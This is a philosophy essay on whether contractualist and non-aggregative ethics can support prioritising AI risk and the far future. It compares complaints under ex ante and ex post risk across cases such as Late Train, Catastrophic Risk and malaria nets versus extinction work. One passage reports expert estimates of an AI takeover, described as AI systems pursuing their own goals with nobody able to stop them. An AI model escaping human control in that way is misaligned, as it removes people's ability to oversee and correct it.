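# Can Contractualist and Non-Aggregative Ethics Support a Priority on AI Risk and the Far Future?

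## What longtermists claim and why adding up complaints matters

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future, thousands or even millions of years from now, is a key moral priority. Its supporters argue that if humanity survives, future people may outnumber those alive today many thousands of times over, so a very small cut in the risk of catastrophe could do more good in total than anything a donor or a government can do for people now. Many moral philosophers do not accept that this larger total creates a duty. Contractualists ask whether an agent could justify an act to each person it affects, and they and others refuse to add different people's losses together. To them, a huge sum of tiny gains may be no reason to let somebody die. The practical question is whether a donor or a government may leave identifiable people to die in order to slightly reduce a risk to vast numbers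 of people.

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) brings together supporters and critics of the view, and includes a version of its best-known defence, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021). A rough calculation with Greaves and MacAskill's figures illustrates the reasoning. In the smallest of the six futures they tabulate, humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, which gives 100 trillion lives. They suggest, as a lower bound, that $1 billion of well-aimed spending has a one-in-100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence, meaning one that would permanently wreck humanity's prospects. If the effect scales with the money, $10,000 buys a one-in-ten-billion chance, which multiplied by 100 trillion lives saves 10,000 future lives in expectation. The same $10,000 spent on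 bednets against malaria, at about $4,000 a life, saves two or three people. But the donation improves any one future person's prospects by only one part in ten billion, so the whole case depends on adding up these tiny improvements across all future people.

### The argument from high stakes

Greaves and MacAskill defend two claims about the most important decisions people face today. They have in mind decisions about how a society or an individual should spend money that could go to any cause, and about which career to choose. Axiological strong longtermism is the claim about value that, in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future begins at some distant date, say a century from now. Deontic strong longtermism is the claim about duty that, in the same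 decisions, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future.

The second claim does not simply follow from the first. Consequentialists think the right act is always the one with the best results, but most other people think morality sometimes forbids the best act and often excuses us from it. A prohibition such as the one on killing an innocent person to save two others is a side-constraint. A permission to favour one's own interests or family, at some cost to the general good, is a personal prerogative. Greaves and MacAskill try to close the gap with what they call the stakes-sensitivity argument, which has two premises:

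1. When an enormous amount of value is at stake, no serious side-constraint applies and the prerogatives are fairly minor, one ought to choose an option close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today are of exactly this kind.

It follows that in those decisions one ought to choose a near-best option. Together with the axiological claim, this implies that one ought to choose one that is near-best for the far future.

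The first premise is weaker than it may seem. It allows absolute prohibitions, such as one on torture, and an absolute permission to save one's own child. Its support comes from cases where refusing to make exceptions looks absurd. Kant held that one should not lie even to save a friend's life, and hardly anyone agrees. In wartime, the needs of the war plausibly override people's ordinary prerogatives to enjoy luxuries or live with their families.

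The second premise relies on the size of the future to make the stakes high. Giving to one organisation instead of another breaks no side-constraint, and a donor who has already set aside a sum for charity gives up little by redirecting it. Greaves and MacAskill admit that the case is less clear for decisions about how much to set aside. Still, they think it implausible that rich societies are anywhere near the limit of what morality could require of them.

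Charlotte Unruh, in another chapter of the 2025 collection, rejects the first premise. Unruh holds that people must help others often enough, but have latitude over whom to help and no general duty to do what is best. Richard Chappell replies in *In defense of stakes sensitivity* with the example of a button that would send a robot lifeguard to a drowning stranger. Pressing it requires no sacrifice, and someone who declined because the rescue would not advance the cause of music would be acting indecently. This is a good objection to unlimited latitude, but it gives less support to the premise as a whole, because the stranger has a life to lose. The harder cases are those in which the stakes are high only because someone has added up many small ones.

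### Contractualism and the refusal to add

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. Curran explains in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, also a chapter of the 2025 collection, that two restrictions govern what counts as reasonable rejection. Under the personal-reasons restriction, people may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, not because it lowers total well-being or distributes it badly. Each such objection is called a complaint, and its strength depends on how much the person stands to lose. Under the individualist restriction, the agent must compare complaints one against one rather than add them together. If the agent must choose between sparing a hundred people a headache and saving one other person's life, the agent compares each headache separately with the death,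 and the death outweighs each of them.

Curran (2025) illustrates the appeal of this view in *Longtermism and aggregation* with a case called Late Train. A bystander sees a driverless train heading for an unconscious man on the track. She can stop it by pulling a lever, but this will make all the passengers somewhat late. Most people think she must pull the lever, however many passengers there are. Yet if being late harms each passenger a little, and these harms add up, then with enough passengers the total harm of the delay exceeds the harm of the death.

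One response is to deny that small harms ever add up to something worse than a death. Curran sets aside this claim about value as apparently implausible. The alternative is to grant that running the man over might be the better outcome but hold that the bystander must still stop the train, because the passengers' complaints may not be added together to outweigh his. Curran's challenge to longtermism rests on this second, deontic view.

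Two deeper considerations support it. John Rawls and Robert Nozick appealed to the separateness of persons. Nobody on the train suffers the sum of all the delays, so nobody has one enormous complaint. Frances Kamm appealed to respect, arguing that weighing trivial losses against a man's life fails to take seriously what he stands to lose. Philosophers disagree about whether respect requires the bystander to ignore the delays altogether or only not to count them as a reason against the rescue.

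The first consideration is weaker than it looks. Chappell argues that someone can care about each person separately, give each interest its due weight and still choose the greatest total, without imagining a super-person who feels it all. That seems right as far as it goes, since the fact that no one experiences a sum does not show that sums are irrelevant to choice. The verdict in Late Train is harder to reject, and it probably does more than either principle to keep people suspicious of aggregation.

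Refusing ever to add complaints together also has awkward results. If the choice is between saving one person from death and ten from quadriplegia, a strictly non-aggregative view favours saving the one, since death is the worst thing anybody faces. Partially aggregative views avoid this. In Alex Voorhoeve's version, as Curran describes it, the agent first identifies the relevant complaints, meaning those strong enough compared with the strongest complaint competing with them. The agent then adds up the relevant complaints, weighted by strength, and chooses the option that satisfies the greatest sum. Quadriplegia is relevant to death, so the agent saves the ten. The passengers' complaints about being late are too weak to count against a death, however many passengers there are.

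Under this rule, whether a complaint is relevant depends on the complaint it is compared with. A headache counts for nothing against a death but counts fully against another headache. Strict and partial views together are commonly called anti-aggregative.

### How the stakes are divided

Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, turned this into a direct attack on the stakes-sensitivity argument, which Greaves and MacAskill first published in 2019. Heikkinen considers two examples that make the first premise attractive: people may lie to save ten lives, and perhaps even kill one person to save thousands. Each person saved has far more to lose than the person deceived in the first example, and just as much to lose as the person killed in the second. Anti-aggregative views therefore yield the same verdicts, so the examples don't support aggregation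 in particular. Heikkinen then supposes that someone could prevent every future broken nail in the history of the universe by leaving one person to die. The total at stake can be as large as one likes. But a person who rejects aggregation will say that what matters is how the stakes are divided among people, and here each person who benefits is spared no more than a broken nail.

A more realistic case is Lisa's Choice. Lisa must allocate $1 million that a will reserves for medical treatment in the United States. She can buy one person a lifesaving treatment, or she can endow a foundation that will run for hundreds of years and treat at least a million people for minor ailments. She knows for certain what each option will achieve. Any anti-aggregative view implies that she should save the one person. Heikkinen argues that a strong longtermist must prefer the foundation, because the future's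 enormous population matters in the longtermist argument only if small benefits to its members add up.

Lisa's Choice may not fall under strong longtermism. The 2019 version covered a "wide class" of decisions, but the 2021 version focuses on money that can be spent on any cause, and Lisa's must be spent on medicine. Heikkinen concedes that the later wording may exclude her, but says the case is meant to make a point about aggregation. Heikkinen adds that human survival may resemble her foundation in reliably producing moderate benefits for immense numbers of people. The comparison treats coming into existence as a benefit, though a smaller one than escaping extreme poverty. Many philosophers deny that it is a benefit at all, but Heikkinen points out that their denial would hardly help the longtermist.

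Greaves and MacAskill reply briefly that anti-aggregative views risk proving too much. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a citizen deciding whether to vote or cut carbon emissions, can expect to bring only a tiny benefit to any other particular person. In at least some of these cases the person clearly has a duty to act, and the most natural explanation is that so much is at stake overall.

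Heikkinen replies that Voorhoeve's kind of view does not dismiss small benefits altogether. On this view, they can justify a trip to the polling station, though not one that means leaving somebody to die on the way. The soldier is a harder case, because he risks his own life while each of his compatriots gains almost nothing from one more soldier, and the relevance rule would seem to excuse him. Heikkinen therefore needs a different reply. Everyone, aggregationists included, has trouble explaining duties to contribute where no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, and a non-consequentialist can say that some duties come with citizenship.

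Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people, and that the examples may therefore differ in a relevant way from a choice between the near and the far future. This is the most important point, because that choice is the one at issue, and it leaves their reply with little force.

Longtermists can fall back on the axiological claim. Greaves and MacAskill observed in 2019 that the most plausible anti-aggregative views are about duty, so even if such views are correct, improving the far future may still be the best thing anyone can do. That might be enough for effective altruists, who want to do as much good as possible with limited resources whether or not duty requires it. Heikkinen replies that this overlooks how demanding anti-aggregative views are, since they require the agent to meet the strongest complaint.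 If someone alive now has that complaint, the longtermist option may be impermissible, and knowing that it would have been best is then no use to a donor.

Chappell objects from the other side. If the better outcome really does include the death of the man on the track, then the bystander ought to pull the lever and also, it seems, ought to hope that her hand slips. It looks incoherent to have a duty that one should hope to fail in. An anti-aggregationist can reply that we shouldn't hope for the larger total, but that moves back towards the claim about value that Curran had set aside. Scanlon's followers can reply that they have no ranking of outcomes, because of the personal-reasons restriction. Greaves and MacAskill's only response to people who reject such rankings is that they too must explain why minor constraints give way when a huge amount is at stake. A contractualist can try to explain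 this by pointing to the individuals who have a great deal to lose.

### Complaints under risk

Most longtermist projects differ from Lisa's foundation in that they aim to prevent grave harm but have only a small chance of preventing it. In Heikkinen's second case, for example, Sarah can give $1 million to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to extremely poor families, which would certainly help about a thousand households. Or she can give it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does fundamental research on AI, for a very small chance of greatly improving an extremely large number of future lives. To compare the complaints, Sarah needs to know how strong a complaint is when the loss is terrible but unlikely.

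Philosophers measure the strength of a complaint in two ways. On the ex ante approach, the agent asks how an option changes each particular person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. The agent picks people out by something like their names, and the strength of a person's complaint is the difference in their expected well-being. On the ex post approach, the agent considers the harms that someone will suffer, whoever it turns out to be, and discounts each by its improbability. Here the agent picks people out by descriptions such as "the person who will die if untreated", which fit different people in different outcomes.

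A case from Curran's chapter, Side Effects, shows that the two can give opposite answers. Exactly one person in a group of a million will die of a disease if nobody in the group gets treatment, and nobody can find out who. A pill would remove the danger, but everyone would have to take it, and it causes nausea. For each person, the nausea is worse than a one-in-a-million risk of death but far less bad than death itself. If *n* is the harm of the nausea to a person and *d* the harm of dying, then *d*/1,000,000 < *n* < *d*.

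Ex ante, every member of the group is better off without the pill, by *n* − *d*/1,000,000, so a million people have a complaint against handing it out and nobody has a complaint against withholding it. Ex post, withholding the pill leaves one person with a complaint of certain death, while handing it out leaves a million people with complaints of nausea. Someone who compares complaints one against one will therefore withhold the pill on the ex ante approach and hand it out on the ex post approach.

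The choice of approach matters here only to people who refuse to add up harms. Someone who adds them up rejects the pill either way, because the total harm from the nausea is a million times *n*, which is more than *d*.

Ex post complaints also depend on how the risks to different people are connected. Curran varies the case so that each of the million runs an independent one-in-a-million risk. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there might be none or several. The chance of at least one death is about 63%, of at least two about 26%, and of at least three about 8%. The agent now faces a series of complaints of death, each discounted more heavily than the one before, instead of a single complaint of certain death.

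Curran argues that most longtermist projects generate only very weak complaints on either approach. Heikkinen adopts the ex ante approach, relying on Johann Frick's defence of it, and concludes that Sarah should give to GiveDirectly. An absolute priority for identified people would mean sacrificing any number of unidentified people to save a single known victim, which Heikkinen agrees is unacceptable. Heikkinen therefore limits this conclusion to cases where the AI research has a higher expected value than the cash transfers, but not an overwhelmingly higher one, whereas longtermists think the difference is overwhelming.

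## The argument that future people's complaints are too weak

Curran tests longtermism on a case called Catastrophic Risk. A philanthropist, Arthur, can either pay to treat ten patients who will certainly die without the treatment and almost certainly live with it, or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk that an AI catastrophe will kill them all, and Arthur's donation would halve that risk. In expectation the research saves 100,000,000 × 5/10,000,000 = 50 lives, forty more than the treatment. Curran argues that people who reject aggregation must tell Arthur to treat the patients, and that they must also favor such treatment over most attempts to improve the far future, because those attempts likewise give each person very little.

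Curran grants longtermists that future people have complaints just as living people do. This sets aside the non-identity problem, the puzzle that an act that determines who will exist seems to make none of those people worse off. Curran argues only against the claim that we owe it to others to protect the future, and leaves open any reasons we have to protect it for our own sake. Curran also assumes that the number of future people stays the same whatever we do. That is a large assumption to make about extinction, which would determine whether there are any future people at all.

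### The verdict on four views

On the ex ante approach, each patient stands to gain an almost certain escape from death, while each of the 100 million people stands to gain a one-in-two-million reduction in risk. A patient's complaint is about two million times as strong as that of any of the 100 million, so a strictly non-aggregative view favours the patients.

Partially aggregative views allow Arthur to add up the smaller complaints if they are relevant to a complaint of near-certain death. Curran argues that they aren't relevant, drawing on Voorhoeve's explanation of relevance. People may give their own lives extra weight, so nobody has to die to save a stranger, but nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a sore throat. When two people need the same help, each can ask whether their own loss is big enough to justify depriving the other. Curran turns this into the Sacrifice Test, under which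 a complaint about harm *x* is relevant to a competing complaint about harm *y* only if a person may let someone else suffer *y* rather than suffer *x* themselves.

Curran then applies the test to a case called Risky Rescue, in which Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a fairly dangerous road. Nobody else can help, and if he crosses there is a very small chance that a vehicle will kill him. Most people think he must cross. If so, a tiny risk of death is not relevant to a likely death, and Arthur may not add up 100 million such risks to outweigh even one patient. Curran concedes that some people feel differently about an abstract version, in which the rescuer has to enter a low-risk death lottery, but gives more weight to everyday cases. The philosopher Tomi Francis disputes the conclusion that such risks can't add up.

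The ex post approach looks more promising for the longtermist. Suppose each of the 100 million ran a separate one-in-a-million risk. About 100 would die without the research and about 50 with it, so Arthur could tell the ten patients that he expected to save 50 others from dying. Even strict contractualists usually allow an agent to save the larger number when everyone has the same amount to lose.

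But in Catastrophic Risk either everyone in the country dies or nobody does, so there is no outcome in which Arthur saves fifty people. Ex post, there are 100 million complaints of death, each discounted by 99.99995%. Arthur can't tell the ten that others will die if he saves them, because he is almost certain that no one else will. Curran concludes that these complaints are also too weak to be relevant, because it would be wrong to let someone die to avoid a five-in-ten-million chance of dying oneself.

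| View | Arthur's choice in Catastrophic Risk | His choice if the risks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, non-aggregative | The ten patients | The ten patients |
| Ex ante, partially aggregative | The ten patients | The ten patients |
| Ex post, non-aggregative | The ten patients | AI research |
| Ex post, partially aggregative | The ten patients | AI research |

Curran finds the difference between the columns acceptable because an expected number of deaths matters only as a guide to what we can really expect to happen. But the difference means that, on the ex post approach, people have less reason to guard against a danger that would kill everyone together than against one that kills the same expected number separately, which many people will find backwards.

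### Objections and replies

One objection is that Arthur's risk was tiny to begin with, whereas longtermists worry about dangers they think are quite likely. Curran answers that only the size of the reduction counts. If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening and we can make it only a millionth less likely, each person's complaint is as weak as before. Curran does allow that if future people can expect to be very badly off, even small improvements for them may deserve extra weight.

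The argument does not apply to a few long-term projects, such as leaving money in trust, because they are fairly sure to work. In the chapter, Curran also considers speeding up human progress, so that everyone in the future lives in the conditions that people would otherwise have reached five years later. This might be more reliable than preventing a catastrophe, but each person would gain so little that their complaint would still be weak.

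Another objection is that Arthur could first decide which complaints are relevant and only then discount them for improbability. Each of the 100 million complaints would then be treated as a complaint of death, so all of them would count, and their sum would outweigh the ten. Curran replies with the example of a proposed flight path over a remote island with one inhabitant. The route would save many passengers a lot of time, at a tiny risk that a plane falls on the islander. If relevance is decided first, the islander has a complaint of death, the passengers' convenience is irrelevant to it, and flying over the island is never permitted. This reply is good because a view that forbids imposing any small risk of death for the sake of convenience would forbid most of ordinary life.

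The most troublesome objection for Curran comes from Natural Disaster, a case that doesn't involve the far future. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of killing all ten million people in a city, and an engineering project would remove the danger. The same money would cure Donald, who is dying of an illness somewhere else. The project saves 5,000 lives in expectation, and governments seem obliged to pay for such projects. Yet it reduces each resident's risk by only one in 2,000, and the volcano would kill either everyone or no one, so both approaches favour Donald. Curran admits that this conclusion would be hard for a contractualist to accept.

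Curran responds by judging whole programmes of prevention instead of single projects. One project will probably save nobody, but a government that funds enough of them can expect at least one to succeed. If each project has a one-in-1,000 chance of averting a disaster, then 3,000 independent projects have about a 95% chance of averting at least one. The complaints of the people who would have died are then almost undiscounted. Curran thinks this won't rescue longtermism, because the programme would have to be impossibly large. It would take about six million projects as unlikely to succeed as Arthur's to reach the same 95%.

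Curran admits two problems with this answer. It works only when success is nearly certain, so Donald's complaint would still defeat a programme with a 70% chance of saving a city, unless the contractualist accepts partial aggregation and counts complaints discounted by 30% as relevant to his. It also makes what a government may do depend on how its projects are grouped. If a programme will almost certainly save lives, adding a project that contributes nothing doesn't change that, so the added project seems justified too, provided the money has no better use.

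To avoid this, Curran offers a second answer that applies to projects one at a time. Earthquake-resistant buildings and evacuation plans reliably save lives when disaster strikes, and their chance of saving anyone in a given year is low only because disasters are rare. Over a long enough period, they probably will save someone. But efforts to prevent a catastrophe in the far future have a low chance of success because we can't control what happens so far ahead, and waiting longer doesn't improve the odds. This seems the better of the two answers, but it helps only people who take the ex post approach, since each resident of the city still gains very little ex ante.

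Curran doesn't decide between longtermism and the refusal to aggregate. A plausible moral theory should not require the bystander in Late Train to let the man die so that the passengers arrive on time. It should also at least permit people to work on catastrophic risks and natural disasters. Curran suggests that perhaps no theory can consistently meet both conditions.

### Malaria nets and extinction

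A similar argument, applied to real charities, appears in Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* (2023), by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator. Rethink Priorities is a research organisation that advises on how to do the most good, and AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. The argument has three premises:

1. Contractualism favours preventing a few grave harms over preventing any number of comparatively tiny ones.
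2. It likewise favours large cuts in a few people's risk of a grave harm over tiny cuts in many people's risk of a similar harm.
3. Nets cut some people's risk of death by far more than work on extinction risk cuts anyone's.

The second premise relies on the ex ante approach. Scanlon takes the ex post approach, but Fischer and his co-author think the ex ante version is more plausible, partly because it can justify vaccination. A vaccine that is in each person's interest beforehand may still kill a few people, who seem to have a strong complaint ex post. To illustrate the premise, they imagine that Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, while 200 other people each have a 1% chance. Someone who can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's should probably help Amy, although helping the others would save two lives in expectation rather than half a life.

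The third premise is factual. A donor to AMF doesn't know which children the nets will save, so the benefit to each possible recipient is fairly small. Rethink Priorities argues that extinction-risk work benefits any one person even less. The philosopher Toby Ord put the largest human-made existential risk other than AI at one in 30. People often assume that a project might reduce extinction risk by one basis point, or one part in 10,000. If that means a ten-thousandth of Ord's figure, each living person's risk falls by one in 300,000. If it means 0.01 percentage points, each person's risk falls by one in 10,000. A particular future person gains even less, because that person will probably never exist. A man produces about two trillion sperm and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so even a given couple is extremely unlikely to have any particular child.

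The conclusion applies to people who accept contractualism. Fischer explained in a later comment that he meant to show that anyone who gives the theory some credence probably shouldn't put all their resources into extinction risk, not to defend the theory itself. The conclusion also depends on the size of the risk. Rethink Priorities concedes that work on AI would clearly beat work on global poverty if the danger to people now alive were large enough and a donor could reduce it by enough. The same goes for some fates worse than death, since a small cut in someone's chance of fifty years of torture might matter more than a large cut in someone else's chance of dying.

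When Rethink Priorities also published the analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers there objected that the argument doesn't favour nets either. One reader imagined that a woman called Mary will die of a rare disease unless somebody spends a billion dollars on her cure. The same sum would buy around 330 million nets and save tens or even hundreds of thousands of people. But if each net cuts someone's risk of death by at most 0.3%, Mary's complaint is hundreds of times as strong as anybody else's. Another reader imagined two missiles, one certain to kill Bob, alone in a field, and the other certain to kill a thousand unknown people in large cities. If we can stop only one, then under the ex ante approach we should save Bob.

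Fischer replied that every moral theory has horrible implications, and that this one was bad but not decisive. He added that donors can use contractualism to choose among the options they are seriously considering, which may not include a billion-dollar cure. That may be sensible advice, but it doesn't answer the objection. If contractualism does rank curing Mary above buying nets, it favours nets only when donors leave her cure out of the comparison.

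### The complaints of people alive today

The factual premise looks weakest in the case of AI, because the people at risk include everyone now alive. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making AI systems do what people intend and recently joined its board, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals with nobody able to stop them, and that he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He puts the risk for next year at about 10% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

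A takeover need not kill everyone, so this is not an estimate of anyone's risk of death. But Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC in September that a 10% risk of human extinction was "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Researchers disagree widely about these numbers, but a contractualist who accepts figures like them cannot assume that AI risk raises only weak complaints from distant people.

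Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone alive, that one research grant cuts that risk by at most one in 10,000, and that a national or industry-wide policy cuts it from 10% to 9%. The figure for a net is the forum reader's guess for an unusually vulnerable person, and the average is lower.

| Option | Cut in one person's risk of death | Strength of complaint compared with the net |
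|---|---|---|
| AI safety grant | 0.01 percentage points or less | One thirtieth or less |
| Malaria net | 0.3 percentage points | Equal |
| National or industry-wide AI policy | 1 percentage point | About three times |
| Cure for one identified patient | Nearly 100 percentage points | Over 300 times |

Ex ante, the net beats the grant and the policy beats the net. The policy could even be justified to the child who goes without a net, since the child is one of the people it protects and gains more from it than from the net. The cure beats everything else, as it did in Mary's case. None of these comparisons depends on future people or on adding complaints together.

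The relevant AI option depends on who is choosing. A government might be able to adopt the policy, but a donor usually can't. A donor who pays for a campaign with a one-in-1,000 chance of getting the policy adopted cuts each person's risk by one in 100,000, far less than a net does. Christiano's main proposal raises a similar issue because it is for the whole industry. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he urged AI labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can keep their models and research secrets safe.

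This also revives the problem of grouping. A hundred grants that each cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points do as much together as the policy. Each grant loses to a net when judged alone, but the grants win when judged as a package. Contractualists therefore need an account of which choices to judge together, and Curran's discussion of programmes shows how hard it is to give one. The natural suggestion is to judge together whatever the agent controls, but this would allow a government to fund a package of grants even if no single donor could justify funding part of it.

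The ex post approach gives a different result. If a charity hands out a thousand nets and each has an independent 0.3% chance of saving a life, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will do so. The complaint of death against withholding the nets is therefore discounted by only about 5%. About eight billion people have complaints of death against rejecting the policy, but each complaint is discounted by 99%. A strict non-aggregationist must therefore choose the nets, even though they save three lives in expectation and the policy saves 80 million.

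Partially aggregative views may well support the policy. Harry must run a tiny risk to save the choking child, but it is much less clear that he must accept a one-in-100 chance of being killed. If he may refuse, then complaints of that size pass the Sacrifice Test. Passing is only a necessary condition for relevance, but if these complaints are relevant, eight billion of them easily outweigh a single patient's. Curran's argument against small reductions in risk doesn't rule this out. So on these views, the size of the reduction matters more than whether the beneficiaries live now or later, and large reductions are most plausible for living people.

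In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter written for *Essays on Longtermism*, Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to estimate how much spending present people's interests would justify if we added them up. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and full-scale nuclear war, and infer that an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They propose measures costing less than $400 billion over the decade, which they expect to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. This would reduce each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives in expectation.

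At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after a steep discount for delay. About 80% of this benefit, some $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, and that alone exceeds the cost. The estimate of 0.1 points rests on judgement, though Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 more realistic. The result is also only partly about AI, since most of the money would go on preventing pandemics and perhaps $10 billion on AI safety and governance.

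A contractualist can't simply accept this calculation, because it adds up small benefits to 330 million people, but part of it holds without the adding. The package costs about $1,200 for each American and gives each a benefit worth about $1,950 on the same assumptions, so a government could justify it to a typical taxpayer as a good purchase for that person. This justification is weaker for poorer citizens, who have more urgent uses for the money. It fails if the money would otherwise have kept identifiable patients alive, because they lose far more than $1,200. The package would also lose a one-to-one comparison with nets, because it does less for any one American than a net does for a vulnerable child.

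Shulman and Thornley accept that present people's interests justify less than longtermists want. Those interests give little reason to build refuges to help civilisation recover after a catastrophe, because most people alive today would never benefit from one. They think governments should pay for such things only as far as citizens are willing to, and that longtermists should try to persuade citizens to pay more. But they also think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one, without imposing extreme sacrifices on people alive now.

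## Whether small risks to many can outweigh certain deaths for a few

Curran's conclusion that Arthur should treat the ten patients requires both a refusal to add up trivial complaints and a theory of risk on which a tiny chance of death is trivial compared with a near-certain one. The usual ex ante and ex post approaches both imply that such a chance is trivial in Arthur's case, but people who reject full aggregation disagree about whether either approach is right. If small risks of death do count, partially aggregative views no longer rule out Arthur's AI research, though strictly non-aggregative views still do.

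### Frick's vaccines

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) is the best-known defence of the ex ante approach. It relies on an example that *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) retells in order to criticise that defence. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of a full recovery and an independent 0.1% chance of dying. Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children but is certain to fail in the other 1,000, whom the doctors can already identify.

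About 1,000 children can be expected to die under either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3. The ex post approach therefore rejects both in favour of Vaccine 1, because one child's death is worse than any child's paralysed leg. Frick ranks Vaccine 2 above Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 above Vaccine 3. Suppose Ann is the only child at risk, and her well-being would be 10 in full health, 8 with a paralysed leg and 0 if she died. Vaccine 1 gives her 8, and Vaccine 2 gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 in expectation. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true for every other child. If a child dies after receiving Vaccine 2, the doctors can say that they did what was best for that child on the evidence they had, which they couldn't say to the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 would leave to die.

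Frick limits this argument with what he calls the decomposition test. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, explains that the test requires an agent to be able to justify every separate action in a policy to each person at the time of acting. Without the test, the argument might seem to let a government draw lots to choose subjects for harmful medical experiments, since the scheme might improve everyone's prospects before the draw. The draw passes the test, but experimenting on the losers fails because by then particular people face severe harm. Vaccine 2 passes because no later step singles anyone out.

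Steuwer applies the test to a story about an Allied air base where only one pilot in four survived their missions. Commanders could have drawn lots to send half the pilots on one-way flights, with more bombs and too little fuel to return, and kept the other half at home. Before the draw, this plan would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival. It still fails the test when the commanders order the pilots who lost the draw to take off.

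Rüger objects that the ex ante approach makes too much depend on what the doctors happen to know. Suppose they have identified the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 can't help, but then lose the records. On the evidence, each child now has a 0.1% chance of dying, just as with Vaccine 2, so Frick's argument permits Vaccine 3. Yet the same 1,000 children would still die. Frick accepts a similar conclusion where identifying the children would cost too much. Rüger doesn't think losing the records could make Vaccine 3 permissible, and this seems right.

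### One known life against eight hundred

A more serious problem arises when the people who gain are not the people at risk. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) describes a lottery that will select 800 of eight million New Yorkers to die. Someone can save either those 800 people or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. Nobody can know in advance whom the lottery will select, so the 800 are statistical lives, while Ted's is an identified life. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 risk of dying. The usual ex ante view treats a risk that small as irrelevant when weighed against certain death, so it implies that we should save Ted. By the same reasoning, we should save Ted's left hand rather than a trillion lives, if the trillion are chosen at random from a large enough population.

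Frick responds that complaints are only part of morality. They give us what he calls reasons of equity, which usually favour identified people. But we also have reasons to make people better off, and these can decide the case in favour of the 800. Francis reports Seth Lazar's objection that if we simply add up these reasons of well-being, we will sometimes have to prevent headaches rather than deaths. Frick accepts that his account must allow adding in the New York case but not when headaches compete with a death.

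Francis replies that this returns us to the original problem, because an account of well-being that drew the line in the right place would already be a theory of partial aggregation under risk, and it would disagree with the ex ante view about Ted. It is then unclear what reasons of equity would add. A pluralist could say that they still matter in close cases, such as one identified life against two statistical ones, but that doesn't supply the missing rule.

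Two other responses keep more of the ex ante approach. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues that different kinds of cases need different models of risk, and reserves the ex ante model for cases in which people's complaints don't conflict when the agent has to act. Steuwer accepts some priority for identified people but compares it to a side-constraint, which most non-consequentialists think a large enough catastrophe can override. This allows us to save the 800 if 800 deaths are enough to override this priority. It also means that when too few deaths are at stake to override it, we should let several random people die to save one identified person's leg.

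### Why Francis thinks small risks count

Francis's main case has the same structure as Arthur's choice. There is a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed, and 100 Texans face certain death. Protecting New York saves 800 lives in expectation, but will almost certainly save nobody. The usual ex ante view and many ex post views favour the Texans, for the same reasons they favour Arthur's patients.

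Francis argues that the New Yorkers' complaints are relevant:

1. If a lottery will kill 800 of the eight million, we should save those 800 rather than Ted.
2. On a partially aggregative view, this must be because each New Yorker's complaint about a one-in-10,000 risk is relevant to Ted's complaint about certain death.
3. Whether one person's complaint is relevant, and how strong it is, can't depend on how many other people have the same complaint or on whether their complaints can be met together.
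4. So each New Yorker's complaint stays relevant when the risks are tied together, so that either everyone dies or nobody does.

The third step requires us to assess complaints one by one but lets us add them up afterwards, so it is weaker than the individualist restriction in Scanlon's contractualism.

Francis also argues against the ex post approach. In Fair Lottery, 99 million people each hold one of 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket dies. We can either stop the lottery or spare 99 million other people a broken finger each. In Unfair Lottery, the choice is the same, but Ted holds all 99 million tickets. Both cases carry a 99% chance of a death, so an ex post theorist has to treat them alike. We surely have to save Ted, so the ex post theorist must treat the broken fingers as irrelevant in both cases.

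But suppose that Bill is the only entrant and holds a single ticket. His risk is one in 100 million, and we may clearly spare people broken fingers instead of removing that risk. We accept similar risks to pedestrians whenever we drive someone with a broken finger to hospital. The fingers are relevant, then, when Bill enters alone. On the ex post approach, they become irrelevant when millions of others join him, although nobody's individual risk has changed.

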